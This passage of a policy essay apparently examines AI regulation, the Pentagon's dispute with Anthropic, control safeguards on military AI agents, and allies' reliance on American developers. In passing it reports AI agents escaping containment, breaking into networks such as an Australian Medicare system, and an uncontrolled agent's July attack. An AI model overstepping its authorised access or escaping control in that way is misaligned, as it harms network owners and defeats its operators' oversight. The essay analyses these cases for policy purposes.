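A hospital in Germany would be worse off in an American court, because the Tort Claims Act excludes harm suffered abroad. But the German government would have a stronger diplomatic case than Australia had over the Medicare intrusion. An army is part of the state, so a break-in by its agent would be an act of the United States even if the agent had exceeded its instructions.

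In every version, the hospital needs to know what the contract said, what the developer had disclosed and who approved the entry, all of which may be classified. An independent investigator with security clearance could establish the facts and tell the hospital only whether it has a claim and how much it should receive. Congress would have to create this scheme, which in most cases would cost considerably less than the harm it is meant to compensate.

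### Would strict duties help China?

Opponents of regulation often argue that every restriction on American developers helps their Chinese rivals. This argument deserves a serious answer, because a country with a model better at hacking could find flaws in American power stations faster than American defenders could repair them.

But the argument depends on how much time or money the duties would take. If OpenAI couldn't buy more computing power, the extra 20% it estimates monitoring would need would stretch five months of reinforcement learning and testing to six. Public estimates of the American lead over China mostly range from a few months to a year, so a one-month delay is not trivial. A developer that can buy more computing power would spend money to avoid the delay.

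Poor control also delays development. In September, OpenAI halted its most advanced work for 11 days because of an escape. A rule that prevented such escapes could make up for part of the time spent complying with it.

The argument is strongest against duties that delay a release without improving anything, such as writing long reports that nobody reads or giving several states the same information in different formats, and weakest against a duty to notify victims, which a developer can do by email. It also assumes that foreign adversaries do not use American models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic discovered the attacks because it was monitoring how people used its models.

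The July attack supports the view that uncontrolled agents are themselves a security threat. A military agent that behaved the same way might enter an ally's network, or attack a Chinese server in what would look like a deliberate act of war. The known harm in 2026 was modest, though, and most of it came from tests with the filters off. The evidence justifies serious containment of the strongest models, but it doesn't show that ordinary coding assistants endanger the country.

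### Who should decide what a military model may do?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts the Pentagon's side well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to an essential supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and an officer under fire should not have to wonder whether the software will support the mission. The Pentagon says that Anthropic once suggested that officials call the company in real time to request an exception, which would have been absurd in a battle.

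A company that declines to sell something is not setting defence policy if the military can buy it elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one. The complaint about a private veto is stronger when only one or two companies have a capability, which may be true of the strongest hacking models for months at a time.

Those who want to stop governments from removing safeguards usually mean two different things. One is limits on *use*, such as Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, which concern which missions are acceptable. An elected legislature should decide that, and Congress could do so by passing a law on surveillance or autonomous weapons that binds the Pentagon whichever supplier it chooses. Amodei's complaint that existing law is out of date is an argument for such a law. Until there is one, "all lawful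 uses" lets the government's own lawyers decide much of what is allowed.

Safeguards on *control* are meant to keep an agent doing what its operators intend. The developer usually knows more about this than the customer, because it has seen the model fail. A general who removes these safeguards gains no control over the agent and may lose some. The government should still be able to turn off a filter that blocks legitimate work, as Britain's AI Security Institute does in its tests, but it should have to put another protection in its place and record who made the decision.

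Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons fits partly into each group. He objected to a use of Claude, but mainly because he thought it would make lethal mistakes. The Pentagon could have tested that claim. Lin found that the Pentagon already evaluates each new version of Claude before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. The two sides could therefore have agreed on a reliability standard in advance, though there is no sign in the court's account that they tried.

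### Allies that depend on American suppliers

OpenAI briefed America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) on its cyber model in April. The briefing is helpful, but it gives them no right to use the model. An allied government can get access only if the company agrees to sell and the United States, which can restrict exports, allows the sale. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows another risk for allies. If the Pentagon can exclude an American supplier within days, an ally that shares systems or contractors with the American military may have to remove the product too, without having had any say in the dispute.

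Allies also have less influence over how developers control their agents. Australia learned about the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI, and its agencies may want to buy protection from the company that broke in. Australia could require notification and containment in its contracts, as the Pentagon could, but developers can more easily refuse a small customer. Allies would have more leverage if several of them bought together.

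A government can reduce the risk of being cut off by running a copy of the model on its own computers. The supplier could then withhold only improvements. France has also looked for a supplier subject to French law, and in January 2026 its defence ministry announced an agreement with the French developer Mistral. Open-weight models offer similar independence at lower cost, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Each option trades some capability for more control. A government that runs its own copy would also have to monitor it, which OpenAI failed to do in July with far more engineers.
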